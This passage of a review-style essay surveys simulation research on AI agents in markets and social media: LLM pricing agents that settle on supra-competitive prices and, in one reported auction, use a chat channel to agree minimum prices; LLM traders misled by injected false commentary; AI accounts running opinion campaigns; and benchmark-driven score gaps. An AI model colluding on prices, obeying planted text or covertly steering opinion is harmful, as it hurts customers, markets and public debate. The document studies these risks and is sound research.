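$$q_A = 100 \times \frac{e^{4(2-p_A)}}{e^{4(2-p_A)} + e^{4(2-p_B)} + 1}$$

units, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two prices, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Both firms start at $1.78, a common resting point in the simulations. A's profit is $(p_A - 1)\,q_A$.

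| Prices | A sells | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.78 | 41.4 | $32.3 | $32.3 |
| A cuts to $1.62, B stays at $1.78 | 57.3 | $35.5 | $23.6 |
| Both charge $1.54 | 46.3 | $25.0 | $25.0 |
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | 47.1 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, $1.93 | 36.5 | $33.7 | $33.7 |

A earns $3.2 more in the round when it cuts its price. In Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the other algorithm then lowers its price from $1.78 to about $1.54. If A also charges about $1.54, it earns $7.3 less than it would have without the cut. One round of punishment therefore outweighs the gain, and A keeps earning less than it would have while prices recover. If neither firm cuts its price, both earn about 87% of the possible profit gain, and customers pay 21% more than under competition.

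### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning algorithms with GPT-4 in almost the same market. In each period, an agent received its cost, up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They didn't tell it to collude or say that its competitor was a computer.

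Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for pricing agents, running each set 21 times for 300 periods. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

The agents sometimes wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such statements affected prices, Fish and colleagues resumed runs from earlier points after replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This experiment is better evidence than the written plans alone, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war. Agents using GPT-5.2, a much newer model, also set high prices.

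Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and set a new price every period. When two competing language-model agents instead saw only summaries of their own results and set a range of prices for 25 periods at a time, prices fell close to the competitive level.

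To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Hiding the competitor's price and summarizing the history lowered prices most. Asking for a range of prices instead of a single one made little difference. They ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

### Objections to the pricing results

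Q-learning is very slow. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices changed hourly. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, but few firms would tolerate years of random experiments. This objection is weaker for language models because they are already trained. At the same hourly rate, the 300 periods in Fish and colleagues' runs would last less than two weeks.

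The simulated markets are also very simple. When Calvano and colleagues added competitors, the profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Letting a firm enter and leave at random weakened punishment more, and price cuts often became profitable. So high prices are less secure where new sellers can enter easily, but they stayed above the competitive level in all of these variations.

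Most studies pair nearly identical agents, but real sellers use different models, instructions and data, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the firms used different pricing algorithms. Bichler and colleagues' results are more mixed. In one pairing, a conventional algorithm that could see its competitor's prices kept slightly undercutting a language model and earned 71% of the profits. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods. In some other pairings, one agent held a high price while the other undercut it, and both prices stayed well above cost.

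If a few words in the agents' instructions can change prices, a simulation can't forecast what customers will pay. But as with Schelling's board, this sensitivity helps identify which conditions matter, such as whether agents can see competitors' past prices. A platform can change some of these conditions.

### What a market designer could change

The simplest response to first-proposal bias is for the platform to hold back proposals for a minute, or until five have arrived, and then show them all in full. A business that responds in 40 seconds would have no disadvantage against one that responds in two seconds. The test with right and wrong documents indirectly supports such a waiting period, but someone should try it in a simulated market before a platform adopts it. Businesses should not see one another's proposals during the wait, because a language model could use them to match prices.

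The platform would still have to put the proposals in some order. Shuffling them for each customer would stop any business from buying or earning a permanent place at the top. Shuffling matters most for agents like Kireyev's five, because whoever ranks the list decides nearly all of their purchases. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers each learn to exploit shopping agents' biases, without any agreement between them. A regulator may therefore not want to leave the ranking entirely to the platform.

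Shorter lists raised welfare in Magentic Marketplace, but they give more power to whoever selects the businesses. A platform could instead let customers filter by verified facts, such as price and parking, before their agents read any descriptions. This would also reduce the influence of manipulative text.

For pricing software, the experiments suggest limiting what sellers' agents can learn about competitors. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon's data services let sellers retrieve current and past prices. A platform could instead provide only delayed or summarized prices. This would help only partly, because customers need to see current prices and a seller's software can pose as a customer. Delaying or summarizing prices might also slow honest price cuts, so the designer should test both effects.

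Direct messages between sellers are easier to restrict. In a simulated auction described in the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. They had been told only to maximize profit. Marketplaces rarely need such a channel. Closing it would remove the easiest way to collude, but Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without one.

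Rules that cover only the instructions or the choice of model would miss much of the problem. Bichler and colleagues recommend that audits also cover how a firm deploys its agent, including what data it sees and how often it acts. An auditor could run the complete system against copies of itself and other pricing software, then force a price cut and watch the response. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, offers a way to check later updates. It runs 100 agents on one model for 30 simulated days, then switches 20 of them to another model. A platform could use the same procedure to look for new failures before letting an updated agent trade with real customers.

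## Simulated financial markets with AI traders

When a shopping agent accepts a bad offer, the loss falls mostly or entirely on its own customer. In a stock market, every order moves a price that everyone else uses. One trader's mistake hardly matters, but the same mistake by thousands can move the price a long way. Researchers have therefore simulated markets in which language models trade, mainly to find out whether the models' mistakes cancel out or add up.

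### Why correlated errors do not average out

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each trader's order into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and what the asset is worth. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as trading that follows a trend or reacts to an analyst's opinion, and it may or may not be an error.

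Suppose there are $N$ traders, the non-corrective part of each one's order has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of these parts have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

The term divided by $N$ shrinks as more traders join. The term $\rho\sigma^2$, which Ross and colleagues call the floor, stays the same. In their data, a single model has a variance of 0.021 and the floor is 0.010, so $\rho$ is about 0.48. For ten traders, the formula gives a variance of $0.011/10 + 0.010$, or about 0.011. If the ten traders were independent, the variance would be 0.002.

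| Traders | Variance if correlated | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

However many of these traders there are, their average is about as unsteady as the average of two independent traders.

### Correlation and capability

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, subtracted the model's usual response to the gap, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

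Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Ross and colleagues looked at two factors, the models' capability and whether they came from the same company. Together, these explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs when the researchers measured capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people comparing models' answers, and 58% when they used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, trading firms can't make the market safer just by buying models from different companies.

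The 21 pairs come from only seven models, though, and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. A weak model that answers erratically will also correlate poorly with any other model, so part of the trend may exist only because capable models answer less erratically.

Higher correlation doesn't by itself make a market riskier. If correlation doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while the variance fell from 0.030 to 0.012, the floor, which is the product of the two, would drop from 0.0090 to 0.0072. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs any fall in variance. They report how correlation, but not the floor, changes with capability, so the panel supports only part of the claim in their title.

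### A market with sound and false information

The simulated market has one stock. Its true value is 100 for the first third of a run, 120 for the second and 90 for the last. In each of 100 rounds, the AI traders see recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a noisy signal of the true value, and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders buy and sell at random. The price then moves in proportion to net purchases. All the AI traders in a run use the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

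Ross and colleagues varied the AI traders' share of the market from 0 to 100% and ran each condition with five seeds. The price stayed closer to the true value as that share rose. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average error was 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Haiku and 2.10 with Sonnet. Sonnet is the most capable of the three but had the largest error, because it traded the most cautiously when it saw a gap between the price and the true value.

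The AI traders receive an estimate of the true value and the noise traders don't, so any rule that buys below the estimate and sells above it would also improve prices. To show that language models add something, the experiment would need a comparison group of traders that follow such a rule.

Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary per round, all with the false claim that the value signal was 25–30% too high and advice to use a lower estimate. Across three seeds per condition, the error grew steeply with the share of AI traders. In markets with only AI traders, it was five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. Every order had pushed the price toward the true value under neutral commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so under the false commentary.

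### How much of the failure was built in

The false commentary probably explains most of the price drop. Traders who believe that a signal of 100 is 25–30% too high will value the stock at only 77 to 80 and push the price down by at least 20. A one-line program that divided the signal by 1.25 would fail in the same way. The traders' errors also could not cancel out, because they all read the same false text.

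The design left open whether the models would believe the text, and they often seemed to. But the commentary contained an instruction as well as a claim, so the runs don't show whether a model misjudged the stock's value or just followed the instruction. Sonnet's low score could mean that capable models are easier to mislead or that they follow instructions more closely.

The runs also don't test whether similarity between models is dangerous, because each market contained only one model. Very different models might also have failed together after reading the same text, since in Ross and colleagues' own theory, mixing models removes only the errors that come from a shared design or training. They add that much of the correlation in their market arises because all the AI traders start with the same cash and shares, so they reach their limits at about the same time. Real traders are unlikely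 to start with identical holdings, and a simulation could easily vary them.

A better test would give the traders different false texts, some claiming the signal is too high and others that it is too low. If prices stayed accurate, the failure would have been caused by the traders sharing the same text, not by the models' gullibility alone. Giving the same text to a mix of models would show how much a variety of models helps.

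### Experiments in which AI herds less than people

US Federal Reserve staff reached a more reassuring result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, using four language models in place of the professionals.

Eight traders act one after another in a market for an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50, rises after a purchase and falls after a sale. Herding means ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority.

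In the basic version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own signals. After one purchase, the price is 70. If the next trader has a bad signal, it cancels out the good news implied by that purchase, so the asset is worth 50 on average and the trader should sell. The AI traders followed their signals in both directions in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price adjusts more slowly because the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news. There, the AI traders followed their signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The AI traders traded the same way regardless of their signals in at most about 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the AI traders did so, they traded against the majority.

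The AI traders' independence was partly a mistake. In almost two-thirds of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, putting it at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. One bought at 15.52 after a bad signal because 30 is more than 15.52, ignoring that the price was low because four earlier traders had sold. In the version with slow prices, herding would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the models never herded. When Hansen and Lee told them when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank that tunes its agents for profit might therefore remove the independence that looks reassuring here.

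Hansen and Lee also changed the colors of the signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, the models traded the wrong way on both signals in a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Trades would therefore be correlated across copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because every copy would make the same mistake at once. Valuing the asset at 70 after any good signal would also correlate trades. Once the price is above 70, every trader that reasons this way sells, whatever its signal. This does not count as herding in the experiment, but in a large market it would produce the correlated orders that Ross and colleagues worry about.

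Hansen and Lee say they are not modeling a realistic market, and they set aside the danger of many firms using the same model. Their result is good evidence that these four models seldom copied other traders unless told to, but it provides little evidence about what happens when thousands of agents read the same news.

### Bubbles among simulated investors

In *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models play human investors instead of AI traders. The researchers based the personas on profiles and transactions from Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors, and included biases such as overconfidence. The main validation used 100 agents running on GPT-4o and covered five months starting in June 2023. Every day, the agents read real news and one another's posts, updated their beliefs, traded, and posted their opinions. Yang and colleagues report that financial bubbles and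 recessions emerge from these interactions.

As in real markets, price changes in the simulated market have fat tails, and investors who trade more earn less. The lower-earning half of the agents turned over 7.03% of their holdings on average and lost 10.52%, while the top tenth turned over 4.02% and gained 6.65%. But as with the earlier market models, matching fat tails doesn't show that the bubbles form as they do among people. The network also links agents that already trade alike and shows them one another's posts, which makes it easier for a shared mood to spread.

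In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona's caution controls its trading in TwinMarket and a similar system, StockAgent. They wrote five descriptions of the same investor, each more cautious than the last. More cautious investors should place smaller orders, but in five of six combinations of system and investor type, at least one step toward caution made the average order larger. The average order from TwinMarket's value investors rose from 0.91% of their wealth under the boldest description to 3.65% under the middle one. Rewording a description without changing its meaning often changed the trades too. Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival system and collected only ten decisions per description. They also used a small model, Qwen3-8B, so GPT-4o may do better. But if a persona's caution doesn't reliably control its trading,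 a researcher can't tell which kind of investor causes a bubble.

An agent that trades through a period covered by its training data may partly be remembering what happened. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which language models recalled exact stock index levels from before their training cutoff, even when instructed not to.

### How many agents make a crash

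Ross and colleagues varied the share of AI traders but left the effect of their number for later work. Wang and Saxena (2026) studied that effect in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. They first asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what to do with 300 shares in various market conditions. When the models saw one unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time. When a model sold, it nearly always sold all 300 shares.

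Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for one stock worth $100, using agents that decide with these probabilities. Each agent acts once every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran each setting with 50 seeds. With DeepSeek's decisions, the false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run for all three models.

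Simple arithmetic explains much of this threshold. Other traders in the market buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If agents sell $s$ shares a second at a steady rate, the price therefore settles at about

$$100 - \frac{s}{80}$$

dollars. When Wang and Saxena had an ordinary seller dispose of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price fell by 2.6%, close to the 2.5% that this formula gives. The headline reaches 14 of every 15 agents. If 200 agents hold 300 shares each and all who see it sell within four minutes, they sell about 233 shares a second, which should lower the price by only 2.9%.

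The rest of the fall comes from how the agents sell. Each agent sells everything in one order, the orders arrive unevenly, and each order moves the price more as the market becomes volatile. When Wang and Saxena turned off the effect of volatility, or split every sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents never caused a crash. Above about 340 agents, the formula alone gives a fall of more than 5%, so a crash is almost certain unless the sales take longer. When Wang and Saxena let agents act at intervals ranging from one to ten minutes, only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed, but 97% of runs with 600 did.

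The number of agents therefore depends mostly on the chosen position size, timing and market depth. The language models contribute the decision to sell everything because of one unconfirmed report. Mixing the three models barely helped, since all of them tend to sell on that report. Giving agents five different investor personas made crashes rare with 200 agents, but crashes still occurred in every run with 400.

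In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 1,500 agents were enough to crash a market five times as deep as their standard one. They point out that this would be about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison holds only if those accounts all own the same stock and follow the same model's decisions. At the simulated price, each would also hold $30,000 of it.

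In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold in every trial when shown a version of it. Wang and Saxena also tested a false 2013 tweet about an attack on the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hacked account. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and often identified the hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, Gemini sold in 96%, which suggests that testing agents only on famous hoaxes would make them look much safer than they are.

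Agents can also make a crash worse without any false news. DeepSeek's agents tend to sell after large price falls once they are losing money, and 400 of them deepened a 9.2% crash to 17.3%. Luna's agents ignored price changes and had no effect on the crash.

The tests of safeguards gave the most useful results. The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with the headline, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' sales pulled that average down too. Stop-loss orders, which sell once a position has lost 3%, made the falls much worse. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks because each wave of sales set off the next, much like the forced sales in the earlier model of leveraged funds. A simple rule that froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an abnormally sharp fall, without waiting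 for the language model, worked better. It cut the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%, but it also caused some needless halts in calm markets, from none to 2.4 an hour depending on the model.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the language models represent | What they share | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | AI traders | Model, starting portfolio and commentary | Better prices with sound information, large errors with false information |
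| Hansen and Lee | AI traders | Trading history, but not private signals | Less herding than among people |
| Yang and colleagues | Human investors | News and posts | Bubbles and recessions |
| Wang and Saxena | AI agents trading for small investors | Headline, position size and length of decision cycle | Crashes with a few hundred agents |

Whether the traders receive the same information explains most of the disagreement. Hansen and Lee's traders receive separate signals and trade one unit at a time, so there can be no rush to sell. Wang and Saxena's agents receive the same headline and sell 300 shares each within minutes. The two results are compatible because a model can ignore what other traders do in the first setting and still sell at the same time as its copies in the second. Only the second kind of experiment is relevant to crashes caused by shared news.

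TwinMarket uses personas to simulate human investors. If the personas trade as people do, its bubbles could help researchers understand how people invest, but they are not evidence that AI traders will cause bubbles.

The type of AI also matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank bulletin, compared language models with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments. The Q-learning agents coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior was varied and unpredictable. This variation seems at odds with the strong correlation in Ross and colleagues' panel. One possible reason is that investors deciding whether to join a run have to guess what others will do, while the models in the panel all reacted to the same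 facts. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving the same models both tasks.

### What central banks and regulators have done

Central banks have so far used these simulations mainly for research. Hansen and Lee's paper is a staff working paper and doesn't state the Federal Reserve's position. They presented it in June 2026 at a conference of the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board.

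That same month, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, started a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The simulation will compare language models with rule-following asset managers under controlled conditions and look for what makes decisions more or less correlated, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The rule-following managers are the comparison group that Ross and colleagues' market lacked. BIS describes the result as a foundation for "future exploratory analysis", not as a forecasting tool. A BIS poster lists testing interventions among the aims, and a proof of concept and a report as the planned outputs.

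In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said this work could help show whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. Breeden also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Breeden raised both as questions for research and did not propose rules.

Official concern grew during the autumn. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering such a test. In November, Jonathan Hall of its Financial Policy Committee warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information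 (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 operational stress test, but that test covers cyberattacks and disrupted services (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026), so it won't show whether trading agents would all sell at once.

In the United States, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions in June 2026, some about herding and correlated trades by AI agents. But the bank regulators' guidance on model risk, issued in April, does not cover generative or agentic AI, as Ren and colleagues note. The European Union's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they get from others.

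Some rules for older trading algorithms already cover part of the problem. US brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published trading agents and found no loss or position limits outside the language model in any of them. These agents are research designs, and a broker could add such limits before customers use them. According to Breeden, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so regulators still have time to test different limits in simulations.

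## Simulated social media, AI evaluators and regulators

The false headline that crashed Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market came from outside the model, whereas users of a social network decide among themselves which posts spread and who gets an audience. Researchers have simulated such networks to study how political divisions form and what changes when AI systems write or edit many of the posts. AI oversight has a similar weakness, because buyers, investors and regulators all rely on published test scores that developers are trying to raise.

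### A minimal social network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users. The users' age, income, religion and party come from an American election survey, and a language model adds an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picks a user at random, and GPT-4o-mini decides what that user does. The user's timeline has five posts from accounts the user follows and five popular posts by strangers. The user can only repost something, write a post about a news headline, or follow someone.

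Three patterns appeared in the five runs. The first was separation by party, which Larooij and Törnberg measured with the E–I index:

$$\text{E–I} = \frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

Here $E$ is the number of follows that cross party lines and $I$ is the number that don't. The average was −0.84, so only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. The second pattern was concentrated attention, with the top tenth of users having 75–80% of all followers and a tenth of the posts receiving 90% of the reposts.

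The third pattern, an advantage for extreme users, was much weaker. More partisan users tended to have more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in followers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg trace these patterns to a feedback loop. A repost introduces the post's writer to the reposter's followers. Users mostly repost what they agree with, so most of the new writers they come across are from their own party. They follow some of these writers, which makes their next timeline more partisan.

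### Six attempts to repair it

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed.

| Change | Separation by party | Concentration of attention | Advantage of extreme users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | No improvement | Much lower | Larger |
| Favor posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Lower | No measurable change |
| Favor posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
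| Favor posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Ordering posts by time cut the most popular user's following from 203 to 56 on average, because popular posts no longer gained extra visibility. But extreme users gained a larger advantage, possibly because their posts stood out more among ordinary ones. Favoring posts that showed empathy and reasoning raised the share of follows across party lines from about 8% to 13%. Hiding biographies hardly affected the separation between parties, which suggests users could recognize their own side from the posts.

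Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm. Their basic platform is a poor test of that claim, because it fills half of each timeline with posts that are already popular. The version that orders posts by time is a better test. In that version, the party clusters remain but much of the concentration disappears, which supports only part of the claim.

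They also regard the measured effects as upper limits, since no commercial platform would make such extreme changes. But the four changes to the timeline affected only the five posts by strangers, so a platform that reordered the whole timeline might have larger effects.

The patterns also appeared with two other language models, but all three were given the same kind of persona. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) varied the personas on a similar platform and attributes polarization in such simulations largely to how researchers write the personas. Larooij and Törnberg, who warned in a critical review of the field that generative simulations are hard to validate, call their findings a starting point. Each run took several hours, so they could not explore many settings.

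Simulations with simple rules take much less computing to repeat. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) uses one to vary a platform's structure and its feed algorithm separately, while keeping the users and the quality of the posts the same. It finds that the algorithm's effect depends on the structure. If that's right, a change to the feed that fails on one simulated platform could still work on another.

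Changes to a feed can also affect what users read without changing whom they follow. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), researchers from Meta and elsewhere showed real posts to 13,835 simulated users over 20 steps. They tried adding verified news, ranking it higher, and linking it to celebrities. All three increased engagement with news, and ranking it higher increased it most. The effect of adding news was similar to that in a study with people. The researchers did not compare the other two changes with human results, so the evidence that ranking has the largest effect comes only from the simulation.

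### When AI edits the posts

AI can influence a social network even if every account belongs to a person. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered an AI tool for improving users' posts, which it has since discontinued. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. On average, Gemma 3 made posts more favorable to feminism and less favorable to atheism.

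To find out what such shifts could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor), and updates it at every step:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

The first term is the person's starting opinion, and $\lambda_i$ is how stubbornly they hold it. The second is what they read from others, where $W_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$ on person $i$. The function $f$ is the AI's edit. Without AI, people read one another's actual opinions.

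Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, slightly against, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 0.80. The average post now expresses 0.44, a shift of 0.04. But readers adjust their opinions to what they read, write new posts, and have those edited too. If everyone is equally stubborn and people influence one another in a balanced way, the final shift is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times 0.04$$

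where $m$ is the share of the original opinion that the AI preserves, here 0.9. When people give 30% weight to their starting opinion, the average ends at about 0.48. When they give it only 10%, the average ends at 0.59, so the network has changed sides.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, basing the AI's edits on those Gemma 3 had made to real posts. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the AI's initial bias. A shift this large probably depends on people holding their opinions weakly. In the simple formula, amplification cannot exceed $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight people give their starting opinion. This limit is about 2.3 when the weight is 30% and 9 when it is 10%.

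The simulated users accept every edit, and their readers always take the edited post as the writer's real opinion. The effect would be smaller if people rejected edits that changed what they meant. Offering users several AI editors may not help much, because models from different companies had largely similar biases. Like the traders' shared errors in the simulated stock markets, these biases would not cancel out.

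### When AI runs the accounts

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a deliberate campaign. It bases 200 simulated people on Reddit users, including how consistently each had held an opinion, then adds 80 AI accounts, about 29% of the total, that argue against the initial majority for 50 rounds.

On capitalism, the share of simulated people who held the campaign's position ended at 35.2%, compared with 2% without the AI accounts. The share rose from 8% to 29.5% on Brexit, from 7.5% to 20% on abortion, and only from 0% to 0.5% on feminism.

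He and colleagues suggest that a strong consensus is harder to overturn, but their own figures don't fit this explanation well. Without AI accounts, 89.4% of the simulated people ended up in favor of capitalism and 79.5% in favor of feminism, yet capitalism lost more support when AI accounts were added.

In the abortion simulations, adding 5 or 20 AI accounts had no detectable effect, while adding 40 began to change the outcome. But in another test, a single AI account among 50 simulated people raised the share against abortion from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. The effect therefore seems to depend on how many people see the posts, not how many accounts there are. A platform that only counts suspicious accounts could miss a single account whose posts its feed shows to many people.

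Removing the accounts didn't always reverse the effect. When He and colleagues removed all 80 after round 10, the campaign's position ended only 1 percentage point above its usual level. When they removed them after round 30, it ended 5.5 points above. By round 30, simulated people were repeating the arguments to one another.

Both the campaigners and the people they persuaded were language models. If these models give in to repeated arguments more easily than people do, all of these effects are too large. One way to check is to run experiments with real participants. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) put participants in networks of 25, where they chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarized than all-human or all-AI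 networks, though the researchers call this result preliminary.

But researchers who measure only polarization could mistake a failure for an improvement. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, the AI pulls everyone toward the same position, so opinions can move closer together while their average shifts in the AI's direction.

### A simulated system for testing AI

Most people who choose an AI model can't measure its abilities themselves, so they rely on benchmarks, standard tests with published scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when everyone responds to those scores. The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator that runs the benchmarks, a media outlet, a regulator and four types of funder. Customers fall into 51 segments, such as cautious hospitals or software developers who trust leaderboards. The AI developers have invented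 names, so that a language model playing one can't draw on a real company's reputation.

A run lasts 40 rounds of one month each:

1. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and their models improve.
2. The evaluator tests every model and publishes the scores.
3. Developers compare their scores with what they expected and revise their beliefs about what each benchmark rewards.
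4. Incidents occur at random, and the media outlet reports on them.
5. Customers switch developers, the regulator decides whether to act, and funders allocate money for the next round.

The evaluator starts with four benchmarks and adds nine more during the run. Each model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication, and acting as an agent. Each benchmark weights these abilities, and developers can't see the weights. The regulator can't see the models' true abilities. It relies on public scores, incidents and news coverage, and can respond with anything from a voluntary commitment to a sanction. An audit slows a developer's research for three months but can't block a release.

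### How a gap arises without cheating

Dave and colleagues measure how misleading a benchmark is by the gap

$$g = \text{published score} - \text{matched satisfaction}$$

Matched satisfaction is the average of how well the model's true abilities meet each customer's needs, with more weight given to customers whose needs are closer to what the benchmark tests. A positive gap means that the score overstates how well the model serves these customers.

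An invented example with only two abilities shows how the gap can grow. Suppose a benchmark gives 80% of its weight to reasoning and 20% to communication, while customers give them 40% and 60%. A developer can improve only one of the two, by 0.1.

| Model | Score | Satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first: reasoning 0.7, communication 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| After improving reasoning to 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
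| After improving communication to 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Customers would prefer better communication, but better reasoning raises the score four times as much, so a developer guided by scores improves reasoning. The model gets better and nobody has cheated, but the score now overstates the model's value by more than before.

The simulated developers learn what the benchmarks reward from errors in their own predictions. Each developer predicts its score from its model's abilities and its estimates of how much each ability counts. If the score is higher than predicted, it raises those estimates, most of all for the abilities in which its model is strongest. Over time, it directs more research toward whatever seems to raise scores.

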